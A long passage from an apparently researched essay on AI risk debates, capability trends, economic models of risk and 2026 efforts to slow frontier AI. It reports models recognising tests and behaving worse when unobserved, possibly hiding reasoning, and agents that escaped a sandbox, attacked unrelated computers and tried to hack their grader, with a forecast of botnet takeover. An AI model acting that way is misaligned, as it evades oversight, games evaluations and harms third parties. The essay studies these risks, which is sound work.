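Other results suggest that good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence than it seems. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, could sometimes tell when it was being tested. When Anthropic's researchers altered the internal workings of a test model so that it treated the situation as real, it behaved worse. Narayanan and Kapoor consider deception a "mere engineering problem" and point out that developers can inspect a model's internals, which nobody can do with a human liar. MIRI answers that training a model to drop suspicious reasoning may only teach it to hide that reasoning. It adds that the first models to deceive their testers do it badly, which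 makes people underrate the danger.

A related disagreement is whether stronger models will resemble today's. Amodei expects humanlike character to remain important, so he trusts current models as a guide to later ones. Mowshowitz expects a sufficiently advanced AI to "get over" that character, as people lose their quirks in a field they have mastered, and to act in whatever way best serves its goals. Amodei's observation that models become more coherent as they learn to complete longer tasks is some evidence for Mowshowitz's view. But a coherent model can also be decent, and no experiment has yet shown which traits would survive a large increase in ability.

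### How fast capabilities grow, and where

METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, reported in March 2025 that the length of software tasks models could complete with 50% reliability had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In November 2026, after seeing internal data, it estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It thought most of the gain came from AI helping with the research, which is the feedback that MIRI and Amodei both describe.

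The wider economy has changed much less. In a 2026 essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan discuss the journalist Derek Thompson's observation that American growth was average and unemployment below 5%. Their theory predicts rapid progress in the laboratory and slow change outside it, so METR's figures do not refute it. The critical essay *AI is Not Normal Technology* replies that the effects may be gradual only at first.

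Narayanan and Kapoor assume that most risk comes from deployment, and that deployment takes time. A more serious difficulty with this argument is that an AI company can adopt its own models immediately. If a company's automated research produced a dangerous system, slow adoption by hospitals and banks would not protect anyone from it.

### Whether defence keeps up with attack

Kapoor and Narayanan accept that slow adoption does not restrain criminals, who can use a new model the day they get it, and write that they "don't think the AI transition will be smooth by default". They base their confidence instead on the record of computer security. Fuzzers, which feed software huge numbers of unexpected inputs to expose flaws, have long found flaws on a scale no human could match. Anyone could download them, but defenders gained more than attackers because they had better access to their own systems.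 They acknowledge that there was a painful period in which 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites.

In April 2026 Anthropic tried to give defenders a head start through Project Glasswing, which limited Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual hacking skills, to selected organisations that would use it to secure their software. Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed the public evidence in June and found that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend at exploiting flaws, but that its gain at finding them was less clear. In October Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were six to seven months behind the best models in cybersecurity.

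Defenders therefore have roughly half a year before attackers can run a comparable model without a company's safeguards. A large software firm can fix a great deal in that time, but Kapoor and Narayanan worry more about schools, hospitals and small government agencies, which often can't. They conclude that governments should use these months to build resilience, since holding models back for longer would require licensing and control over published research. But they also describe the American government as bad at the patient, cooperative work needed for resilience, and they don't expect the institutions involved to do it well without reform.

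Biological attacks are harder to defend against, because vaccines take time to reach people. Kapoor and Narayanan answer that an attacker still needs materials, equipment and practical skill, and that governments can make all of these harder to get. MIRI doubts that any such defence would hold against a misaligned superintelligence. Amodei warns that using good AI systems to restrain bad ones may not work, because companies train them in similar ways and they may all fail together.

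### What surveys and forecasters say

The largest survey of AI researchers, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* by Katja Grace and colleagues (2024), received responses from 2,778 people who had published at leading conferences, about 15% of those invited. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The mean was higher, at 16%, because a minority gave very high figures.

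These estimates are not very stable. When Grace and colleagues asked other respondents about the same outcome resulting from a failure to control AI, the median was higher, at 10%. Disaster from one cause can't be more likely than disaster from any cause, so the wording evidently affected the answers. One person's estimates can vary too. MIRI quotes Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, as saying that he would tell governments the risk is 10% within 20 years, and on another occasion that he thinks it is above 50%.

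In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the nuclear survey described earlier, held a tournament in which 89 superforecasters and 80 experts debated several threats to humanity. In 2023 it brought together eleven people worried about AI and eleven sceptics, most of them superforecasters, to argue for eight weeks. It published the results in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024).

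| Group | Event | Median probability |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 survey | Extinction or permanent, severe loss of power | 5% |
| AI experts, 2022 tournament | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 tournament | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 0.38% |
| Worried group after the 2023 debate | Extinction or unrecoverable collapse caused by AI by 2100 | 20% |
| Sceptics after the 2023 debate | Extinction or unrecoverable collapse caused by AI by 2100 | 0.12% |

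The worried group initially put the chance of an AI catastrophe this century at 25%, and the sceptics put it at 0.1%. Eight weeks of debate barely changed these estimates. Both sides came to understand each other's arguments, so misunderstanding was not the main cause of the disagreement. They also looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds, but even the best candidate, evidence that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown, would close only a small part of the gap. Their forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer. Using a broader definition of a very bad outcome from AI, the sceptics gave it a 30% chance and the worried group gave it 40%. Much of their disagreement about this century was therefore about how soon AI could become powerful enough to cause such an outcome.

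The institute later checked some of the tournament's short-term forecasts. Superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts had given it 8.6%. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. This should reduce confidence in forecasts that rely on slow progress. But participants who did better on the short-term questions did not hold systematically different views about extinction.

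These figures do not measure the default outcome, because the questions generally did not ask people to set aside what they expected governments to do. MIRI's figure of over 90% assumes no aggressive policy response. Part of the gap between 5% and 90% therefore exists because people were estimating different things, but the debate shows that they still have a very large disagreement when they answer the same question.

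### How much risk growth is worth

Suppose people did agree on the probability. The economist Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asked how large a risk of extinction would be worth taking for faster growth. In his first model, running advanced AI raises everyone's consumption by 10% a year and carries a fixed yearly chance of killing everyone. To compare the two, he uses the value Americans place on a year of life, about $250,000, or roughly six times what an average person consumes in a year. It makes sense to run the AI for another year as long as

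yearly risk × value of a year of life < yearly growth,

with the value of life measured in years of consumption. At a risk of 1%, the cost is 6% and the gain is 10%, so society should go ahead. At 2%, the cost is 12% and society should stop at once. Jones chose both risks only for illustration, and nobody can currently tell them apart.

As people get richer, they have more to lose, so the 1% risk eventually stops being worthwhile. When that happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure with γ (gamma). If γ is 1, doubling consumption adds the same amount of welfare for rich and poor people. Society should then run the AI for 40 years, until people are 55 times richer, and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. If γ is 2, extra consumption loses its value faster and welfare has an upper limit. Society should then stop after four and a half years,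 with people 57% richer and a total extinction risk of 4%.

Jones's second model treats AI as a single gamble. The table gives the highest chance of extinction that would be worth accepting for each benefit AI might deliver if it goes well. Halving the death rate raises life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and half the death rate |
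|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

If γ is 2 or 3, even unlimited wealth justifies only a small risk, because rich people gain little from more wealth. Longer lives justify a much larger risk, because people are then risking years of life to gain more years. The superforecasters' 0.38% is below every threshold in the table, so someone who accepts that estimate should go ahead. MIRI's 90% is above every threshold except the two for infinite consumption with γ close to 1. The researchers' median of 5% falls in between, so for someone who accepts it, the decision depends on γ and on what AI does for medicine.

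Caring more about future generations can lower or raise the acceptable risk from AI, depending on whether AI lengthens lives. With infinite consumption and a γ of 2, Jones finds that it lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI does not lengthen lives. If AI does, the acceptable risk rises from 30.4% to 91.2%, because all later generations would live longer too.

A figure as high as 91% is a good reason to examine the model's assumptions. The model offers only two options, taking the risk now or never having the technology. Jones acknowledges that waiting might make AI safer, and a society that could have the same cures twenty years later at a tenth of the risk should not accept anything close to 91%. He also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of people, whereas many think extinction is worse because nobody would be left to recover. *The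 Economics of p(doom)* (2025), which uses the same kind of welfare function, adds that economists estimate γ from individuals' choices, such as how they spread their spending over time, and that these choices may reveal little about how much extinction risk humanity should bear.

### The case for adopting slowly

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, study the timing that Jones leaves out. In their model, each sector of the economy can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have a disastrous use. If it does, some sectors that have switched will be unable to switch back, and a more powerful technology will do more damage. Nobody knows at first whether the technology has such a use, but each year without a disaster is evidence that it doesn't, so society learns by waiting.

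A sector should switch when the extra output it would gain now exceeds the expected loss from being stuck with the new technology after a disaster. For example, suppose that:

- the new technology starts out 20% more productive and grows by 3% a year, against 1% for the old one
- after a disaster, it does twice as much damage as the output it produces, and a sector that uses it has a 50% chance of being stuck
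- if the technology is flawed, the disaster has a 10% chance of striking each year
- society values next year's output 5% less than this year's

If people initially think there is a 20% chance that the technology is flawed, the sector should wait about nine years before switching to it, by which time their estimate will have fallen to about 9%. If their initial estimate is 2%, the sector should switch immediately.

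The model's most surprising result is that faster growth is a reason to wait longer if the possible damage is large and hard to reverse. If the new technology grows by 4% a year instead of 3%, the sector should wait nearly twelve years rather than nine. Faster growth makes a disaster worse, and it also makes the distant future so valuable that a few years' delay matters less. People who expect AI to transform the economy often treat this growth as a reason to hurry.

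Private firms adopt the technology too early because they bear only part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman would correct this with a different tax for each sector. Where that is impractical, they would keep the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen far enough. Such a rule could, for instance, keep AI out of power grids while letting people use it to write advertisements.

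The model fits harms such as disinformation and cyberattacks better than extinction, since it assumes that society survives the disaster and can still abandon the technology in some sectors. It also assumes that people learn at the same rate no matter how little they use the technology, and that "no news is good news". The last assumption is reasonable if a technology's dangers tend to become visible, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect. If MIRI is right, a misaligned system would behave well until nobody could stop it, and years without a disaster would make people more confident even though they were no safer.

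## The 2026 attempt to slow AI development

The economic case for adopting AI slowly assumes that someone can slow it down. In September 2026, the heads of several leading American AI companies said publicly that they wanted to slow AI development. The following months tested whether competitors who agree that a technology is dangerous can restrain themselves and each other.

### How Amodei changed his mind

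In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Dario Amodei of Anthropic called a substantial slowdown untenable. He argued that if every company in the democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would keep going, because AI is so valuable to them and nobody can enforce an agreement.

By June Amodei wanted binding rules. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compared AI to cars, aircraft and medicines, and proposed that outside experts test every model trained with more than a certain amount of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could block a model that posed unacceptable risks. Anthropic had until then mostly supported transparency laws, because nobody knew what form the risks would take, but he thought the hacking skills of its Claude Mythos Preview had removed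 much of that doubt. The rules would not necessarily slow development, since a company whose models kept passing the tests could go as fast as it liked.

Pressure for a slowdown grew over the summer. OpenAI revealed that models it was testing had broken out of their confined environment, reached the internet and got into Hugging Face, a site where developers store and share code. In late July OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, said that developers might have to slow down voluntarily so that society could catch up, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development* (2026). Around the same time, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei, petitioned the American government to help "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

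In August, OpenAI paused its frontier training after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the sealed-off system where developers test models (Heath, 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*). On 8 September, Jacob Coxon, who had trained models at OpenAI and Anthropic, left the industry and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives".

Four days later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for a slowdown and gave two reasons for changing his mind. One was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly that summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. He feared that this process could outpace people's ability to understand and control the results. METR's November estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before supports his claim that progress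 had sped up.

Amodei's other reason was the Hugging Face incident. A large group of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) had attacked computers unrelated to their task, without being asked to. He described some of them as sacrificing themselves for the group's success. The group also tried to hack the "grader" scoring its work. Nobody was hurt and the damage was small, but he worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable and equally misaligned group could take over the whole internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He said similar but milder incidents had happened at other companies, including his own.

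The incident is good evidence that agents can work together towards an aim nobody gave them. It is much weaker evidence for Amodei's botnet forecast, which depends on how quickly the agents' abilities grow and how quickly defenders improve. He predicts that agents will become able to do this between March and September 2027.

He also said he had seen little point in a pause when others proposed one in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world. Studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Researchers can learn a great deal from current models, and he believed that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

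This is a good answer to what people would do with the time, but it does not address his own objection from January. Faster progress and a frightening incident make a race more dangerous, but they don't make an agreement with China easier to enforce.

### What the companies offered, and on what conditions

By "pacing" Amodei meant giving companies enough time to make their models safe, without halting training. He proposed three steps, which companies and governments need not take in order:

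1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators, such as METR, lasting access like that of an employee. They check how it trains its models as well as the finished models, and report incidents. Bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks in a similar way.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

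Anthropic committed immediately to admitting evaluators, whatever its rivals did, but any measure that would slow its own development depended on other companies or on governments. Amodei noted that some useful kinds of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. The obvious difficulty is competition law, which generally forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back their products.

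Altman and Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, agreed within hours, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, also supported the idea. Altman promised evaluators access to OpenAI too. Berkowitz (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*, quotes Musk's endorsement, "Dario is right", and notes that Anthropic is a major customer of Musk's data centres.

Altman had been thinking along the same lines. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026), published the day before the essay, described a staff meeting at which Altman had discussed coordinating a voluntary pause with rival laboratories. He accepted that the shift towards safety would require sacrifices but thought them worthwhile, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for 'Pacing' AI Development* (2026). Those sacrifices would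 be considerable. In August OpenAI had said it would slow the development of its newest model, Astra, because of cybersecurity concerns. By 11 September it had launched Astra, and so many people were using it that OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan.

The companies were thus willing to let outsiders monitor them without waiting for anyone else, but they wanted others to slow down too before they slowed much themselves. This makes commercial sense because an evaluator costs a company some money and causes it some embarrassment, while a delay of months may lose it its customers.

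David Sacks, who advises President Trump on AI, replied that the companies were free to slow down. He was right that no law forced them to train new models so quickly, and Anthropic later showed that a company could delay a model on its own. But a company that slows down alone falls behind its competitors and does little to reduce the danger from them. This is a collective action problem, in which each party's own incentives lead to a result that is worse for all. Sacks's reply is therefore a good answer to companies that say they have no choice, but a weaker one to companies that ask the government to slow all of them equally.

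### The charge of self-interest

Some critics thought Amodei was protecting his company's position. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya wrote that Amodei was making the case to "stop open source" and concentrate power in Anthropic. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. It was preparing to go public, had been profitable for two consecutive quarters and was boasting of a possible $30 trillion market.

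A slowdown could help whichever company is ahead when it starts. Compulsory testing is also harder on small companies, and on developers who publish their models for anyone to download and cannot recall them afterwards. But Altman backed the call even though OpenAI would lose from a rule that froze the ranking with Anthropic in front. Amodei would have had the same commercial reasons to write the essay if the Hugging Face incident had never happened, so those reasons don't show whether the danger is real, and people should judge the incident on the evidence about it.

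Karpf makes a better point when he asks whether the AI industry should be allowed to regulate itself at all, a question that applies even if Amodei is sincere. Karpf thinks the unregulated race is "a recipe for the worst possible outcomes". He and Amodei are closer than the title of his article suggests, since both want the government to set rules. They differ over how much influence the head of the leading company should have on those rules.

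### The problem of China

Amodei's answer to his own January objection is to slow China down by other means. After his September essay, Anthropic's policy chief, Sarah Heck, called for an end to sales of the most advanced chips to China. Anthropic has argued that democracies hold a substantial lead in computing power, the most important ingredient of frontier AI, and that their main task is to avoid squandering it. In November Amodei backed three congressional bills to tighten chip controls.

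Whether this is enough depends on the size of the lead. In October, Epoch AI estimated that downloadable models, the best of which are made by Chinese companies, were six to seven months behind the frontier in cybersecurity. If that is roughly the American lead, the extra year or two that Amodei wants would use up all of it, unless chip controls slowed Chinese companies by a similar amount. The least certain part of his plan is his belief that a coordinated slowdown need not sacrifice the lead.

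The two halves of the policy also conflict, because China is supposed to cooperate on safety with a country that is trying to keep it behind. A Chinese official might see the offer much as Moscow saw the Baruch Plan. More modest cooperation has been possible. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) welcomed a hotline that the White House had set up with China for reporting AI incidents. The two countries were probably able to agree on it because neither had to give up any advantage.

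### The White House Accord

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*).

The signatories were Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of the chip designer Nvidia, Amodei and Musk. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of controls and audits that companies should set up if they train and deploy frontier models:

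1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should keep models from getting into other people's systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent auditor or evaluator from outside assesses whether the controls are working.
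4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and accepted that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense. For now, the Accord is voluntary and has no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies should police themselves. The NIH could restrict the grants of biologists who broke the recombinant DNA guidelines, but the Accord gives nobody a comparable power.

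The four layers don't limit how fast a company may develop AI. An outside auditor who checks controls may also see much less than an evaluator with an employee's access. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei called the Accord only "a start", while Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Good internal audits could satisfy someone who expects ordinary institutions to cope, but not someone who thinks AI is advancing faster than its developers' ability to control it.

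On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The board committee might help in such cases, because the Accord would have the teams that check the controls report to independent directors as well as to executives. But directors also have to think about money, and according to Basu, OpenAI was then reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. Altman did say that OpenAI would delay selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions".

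### Whether anyone has slowed down

Anthropic has slowed down a little. On 30 November Amodei announced that the company would start pretraining its next generation of models in January instead of November. (Pretraining is the longest stage of training, in which a model learns from vast amounts of data.) *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that no incident caused the delay. Anthropic wants the time to improve the next model's alignment and protect it from theft, and will wait longer if it isn't satisfied by January. It is also holding back the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse, and is moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work, in addition to the dozens who had already moved.

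Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. That is a fair description of Anthropic's competitive loss, since six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead, but it overstates the benefit. One of the extra years he asked for in September equals almost nine such delays, and a delay by one company postpones only that company's models.

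Anthropic is voluntarily trying a waiting period. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on improving later models. New generations currently take months, so two weeks makes little difference. But if AI sped up research so much that each model could build its successor within days, the wait would become the main limit on speed. A 14-day wait would allow at most 26 generations a year. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, citing Reuters, notes that Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, and a 90-day wait would allow at most four.

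Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news. A one-morning rise can have many causes, but investors evidently did not see the delay as a disaster. A cynic could say that Anthropic gave up very little. It may also be encouraging that a company can show some restraint without investors punishing it.

Other companies sent mixed signals. OpenAI had paused some training in August. On the day of Amodei's announcement, Altman and Brockman proposed shared safety standards in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, but consider it "imperative to continue building smarter AI". Such a limit would not slow development until AI approached it. The day before the announcement, Google DeepMind had credited a leap in its Gemini models to self-improvement, the process Amodei wants to restrain.

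Anthropic's record made its call harder to trust. On 18 November the Center for AI Safety, an American research and advocacy group, published a statement calling the company "not a safe AI company". The main complaint, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026), was that Anthropic warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also pointed out that in February it had dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally. They counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week. The signers ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster, so they probably disagreed about the remedy.

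Amodei defends the strategy as a "race to the top". When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he finds that those companies soon take more interest in the practice. He concedes that leading the field also speeds it up. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic's example encourages others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety, and that, as Amodei admits, a company does not have to lead the field to set a good example. Mowshowitz considers even the best current practices "woefully inadequate", so he does not think the improvement in safety justifies the faster race.

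Their disagreement comes from their views of the default outcome. In the November essay, Amodei says that the right choices can make the risks very small, and rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. He clearly considers the default undetermined. Mowshowitz accepts that careless developers can make the risks much worse. He thinks Amodei also claims that careful developers can make them small enough, but doesn't argue for it.

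### Three bills in Congress

In the same essay, Amodei asked Congress for a law that would require companies to assess the risks of their models, submit to tests and audits, and let evaluators work inside the company. The law would also limit how fast AI can be used to improve AI, and control the pace of frontier development more generally. Companies would have to assess risks when they start training a model or using it internally, as well as when they release it, because they can use a dangerous model in their own research long before anyone else sees it. He wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and does not think that obeying the law should protect a company from being sued.

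By 4 December, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals, none of which had become law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), published by Transformer, compares them. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of frontier models and let the government block dangerous ones, and none would override stronger state laws. The proposals differ in who bears the burden of proof and what they must prove.

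| Proposal | Distinctive rule | Burden of proof |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | No binding federal safety standards | Mostly on the government, which needs grounds to block a model |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Approval before an advanced model's release | On the developer, before release |
| SAFE AI Act (a discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside companies, liability for models' unintended actions against third parties, and possible limits on how fast capabilities grow | Mostly on the government beforehand, with the developer liable after harm |

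The MONITOR Act comes closest to the licensing of aircraft and medicines, but nobody yet has a reliable way to show that a frontier model is safe. The regulator would have to either accept weak evidence or refuse approval, and refusing every model would amount to a moratorium on releases.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the government would have to justify blocking a model when the developer holds most of the evidence. The SAFE AI Act would reduce this disadvantage by putting government evaluators inside the companies. The SAFE AI Act's liability rule, like liability rules generally, would deter too little when the damage exceeds what a company can pay.

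The SAFE AI Act is also the only one of the three that Transformer describes as allowing limits on the pace of progress, which Amodei and Altman had asked for. It has one Republican backer. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start, so even if Congress passed it in January 2027, they would not apply until the middle of 2028, well after the date by which Amodei fears a group of agents could take over the internet.

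### The cryptography disclosure

On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI did act together. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), they announced that while testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the American government first. They did not name the algorithms, and they are withholding their methods. The companies say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the newer American standards designed to resist quantum computers. Both will switch to those standards in the first half of 2027, earlier than planned.

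Governments took the discovery seriously. The Record reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026) that the National Security Agency, which protects the American government's most sensitive networks, had issued a call on 2 December to "immediately accelerate" the same switch. Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the findings were new and valid and concerned algorithms in current use.

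Withholding the discovery was much easier to agree on than a slowdown. Everybody could see that criminals and spies could use the methods to attack systems that rely on the weak algorithms. A remedy already existed and needed only time, so the companies knew what they were waiting for. Computer security researchers also have a long tradition of telling the people who can fix a flaw before they tell the public. Each company gave up little beyond some scientific credit, as neither had to stop building better models.

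According to the New York Times, the NSA also asked both companies to pause their cryptography research and leave any further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. The companies did not announce a pause in their joint statement. They said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to keep their models from helping people develop new attacks.

The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research, because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less*, 2026). Two of the companies say they found weaknesses separately, which supports her argument, since a third could do the same. Secrecy can therefore protect the old algorithms only for a while, and the people who run banks, hospitals and government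 networks have to replace them before someone less careful finds the same weaknesses.

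## What the cases have in common and where they differ

Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to withhold their findings in cryptography, but the slowdown both had called for has mostly not happened. The older cases vary just as much. Biologists stopped some experiments after a single open letter, whereas the United States and the Soviet Union talked for years without agreeing to give up nuclear weapons. The table compares the technologies on six features that could explain these differences. The 1946 plan and the later history of nuclear weapons share a row because they concern the same technology.

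| | Scarce material or facility to control | Who can go ahead | Separating good uses from harmful ones | Failures | Warnings before a catastrophe | Who gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Yes, enriched uranium and plutonium | Dozens of states could, but only ten have | Partly possible, but one enrichment plant can serve both | A city can recover; the world might not recover from a large war | Two destroyed cities, then false alarms | Governments that want security |
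| Nuclear power | Yes, reactors and their fuel | States and large utilities | Partly possible, for the same reason | Severe but regional | Smaller accidents | Utilities, electricity users and people who breathe cleaner air |
| Recombinant DNA | Little beyond ordinary laboratory supplies | A few laboratories in 1974, thousands later | Fairly easy for most experiments | Probably small with weakened bacteria | Tests in small steps | Scientists, then companies and patients |
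| Engineered pathogens | Hard to control, since viruses multiply | Specialised laboratories in many countries | Hard, since vaccine makers and attackers can use the same result | Nobody can recall a pandemic | Laboratory accidents, though perhaps not with the worst virus | A small research field, and the public if the work helps against pandemics |
| Mirror life | Unclear, since key parts do not exist yet | Nobody yet | Fairly easy until someone makes a mirror ribosome | Possibly permanent | None from a living organism | Few people, since most of the hoped-for drugs do not need it |
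| Frontier AI | Partly, through advanced chips | A handful of companies, and many more people with downloaded models | Hard, since one model does both | Mostly minor so far, but loss of control might be permanent | Many small failures, whose value as warnings people dispute | Companies, governments and a great many users |

### What made restraint workable

Restraint came most easily where people had little to give up. The biologists of 1974 postponed two kinds of experiment for about seven months, and nobody earns money from mirror bacteria. Most of the countries that joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty did not want a bomb. In the 1946 talks on controlling atomic weapons, by contrast, each side would have had to give up what it considered its main protection.

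Arms control in general fits this pattern fairly well. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), a paper on how AI developers could back up their promises, lists past successes, including bans on blinding lasers, exploding bullets and weapons on the Moon. Armies could do without any of these. But the list also includes the ban on chemical weapons and limits on nuclear weapons. Governments had wanted both kinds of weapon enough to build them in large numbers, so the agreements can't be explained only by how easy the weapons were to give up.

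A scarce material helps governments stop people who don't want to cooperate. Encryption had no such material, and Vermeer (2024) treats its history as a warning in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a study for the American research organisation RAND. Until the 1970s hardly anyone outside government needed encryption. Then academics invented public-key cryptography, which lets strangers exchange secret messages without first sharing a key, and the National Security Agency feared losing the ability to read foreign communications. The American government classed strong encryption as a munition and restricted its export. But banks and online shops soon needed it, American software firms lost sales to foreign rivals, and determined users abroad got it anyway. The government lifted most of the restrictions within a few years of a critical report in 1996.

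Still, a scarce material is neither necessary nor sufficient for controlling a technology. Recombinant DNA research did not depend on one, and the 1946 plan for international control of atomic energy failed even though rich uranium deposits seemed rare.

A moratorium is also more likely to hold when few people are able to break it, since one defector can be enough. After biologists developed CRISPR-Cas9, a precise tool for editing genes, some called for a halt to making heritable changes to human embryos. In 2018 a Chinese scientist announced that he had made such changes. A court sentenced him to three years in prison, but Vermeer points out that other researchers had known about the work and had not stopped him. Defection from the 1974 moratorium was less likely because few laboratories could do the experiments it covered.

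Apparent restraint is weak evidence of real restraint when nobody can check it. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that decades of negotiation have not produced a formal verification system for the Biological Weapons Convention. The Soviet Union ran a secret biological weapons programme while it was a party to that treaty.

Warnings make people more willing to act, but they often come late. Vermeer cites the Collingridge dilemma, in which people can easily change a technology while it is new, but by the time they can see what it will do, changing it has become hard. Klyman and Piliero observe that nuclear governance was a response to Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and hope that AI governance will not need a comparable event. Biologists, by contrast, acted on mirror life before anyone had built it.

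Even clear evidence can leave people in doubt. Ankit Panda, a nuclear policy analyst, gives the example of the first Soviet nuclear test in a paper for the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026). American aircraft collected radioactive particles from the test in 1949, but analysts disagreed about whether a weapon had produced them, and President Truman apparently continued to doubt that the Soviets had the bomb. AI progress might be even harder to judge, because it may be gradual and never have a "Hiroshima moment".

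Some features of frontier AI make restraint easier, including its dependence on advanced chips and the small number of leading companies. But its potential gains are larger and more widely shared than those of any other technology in the table, and its good and harmful uses are hard to separate. In 2023 an open letter called for a moratorium on some AI research, but according to Vermeer, even many of the people who wrote and signed it ignored it. He thinks the right precedent depends on how AI develops. If dangerous systems need scarce resources, nuclear controls are a useful model. If they become cheap to build, shared norms like those of the geneticists look more promising than export controls like those on encryption.

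Six cases are far too few to establish which feature matters most, especially as two of them involve the same uranium. They do suggest that a technology's danger does not by itself make restraint easy. Engineered viruses are more dangerous than the gut bacteria of 1974, but people have found it much harder to agree about the viruses.

### Why the record seldom reveals the default

Most of the outcomes came about under special rules, so they are poor evidence of what would have happened without those rules. This makes it hard to judge from these cases whether past optimists or pessimists were right.

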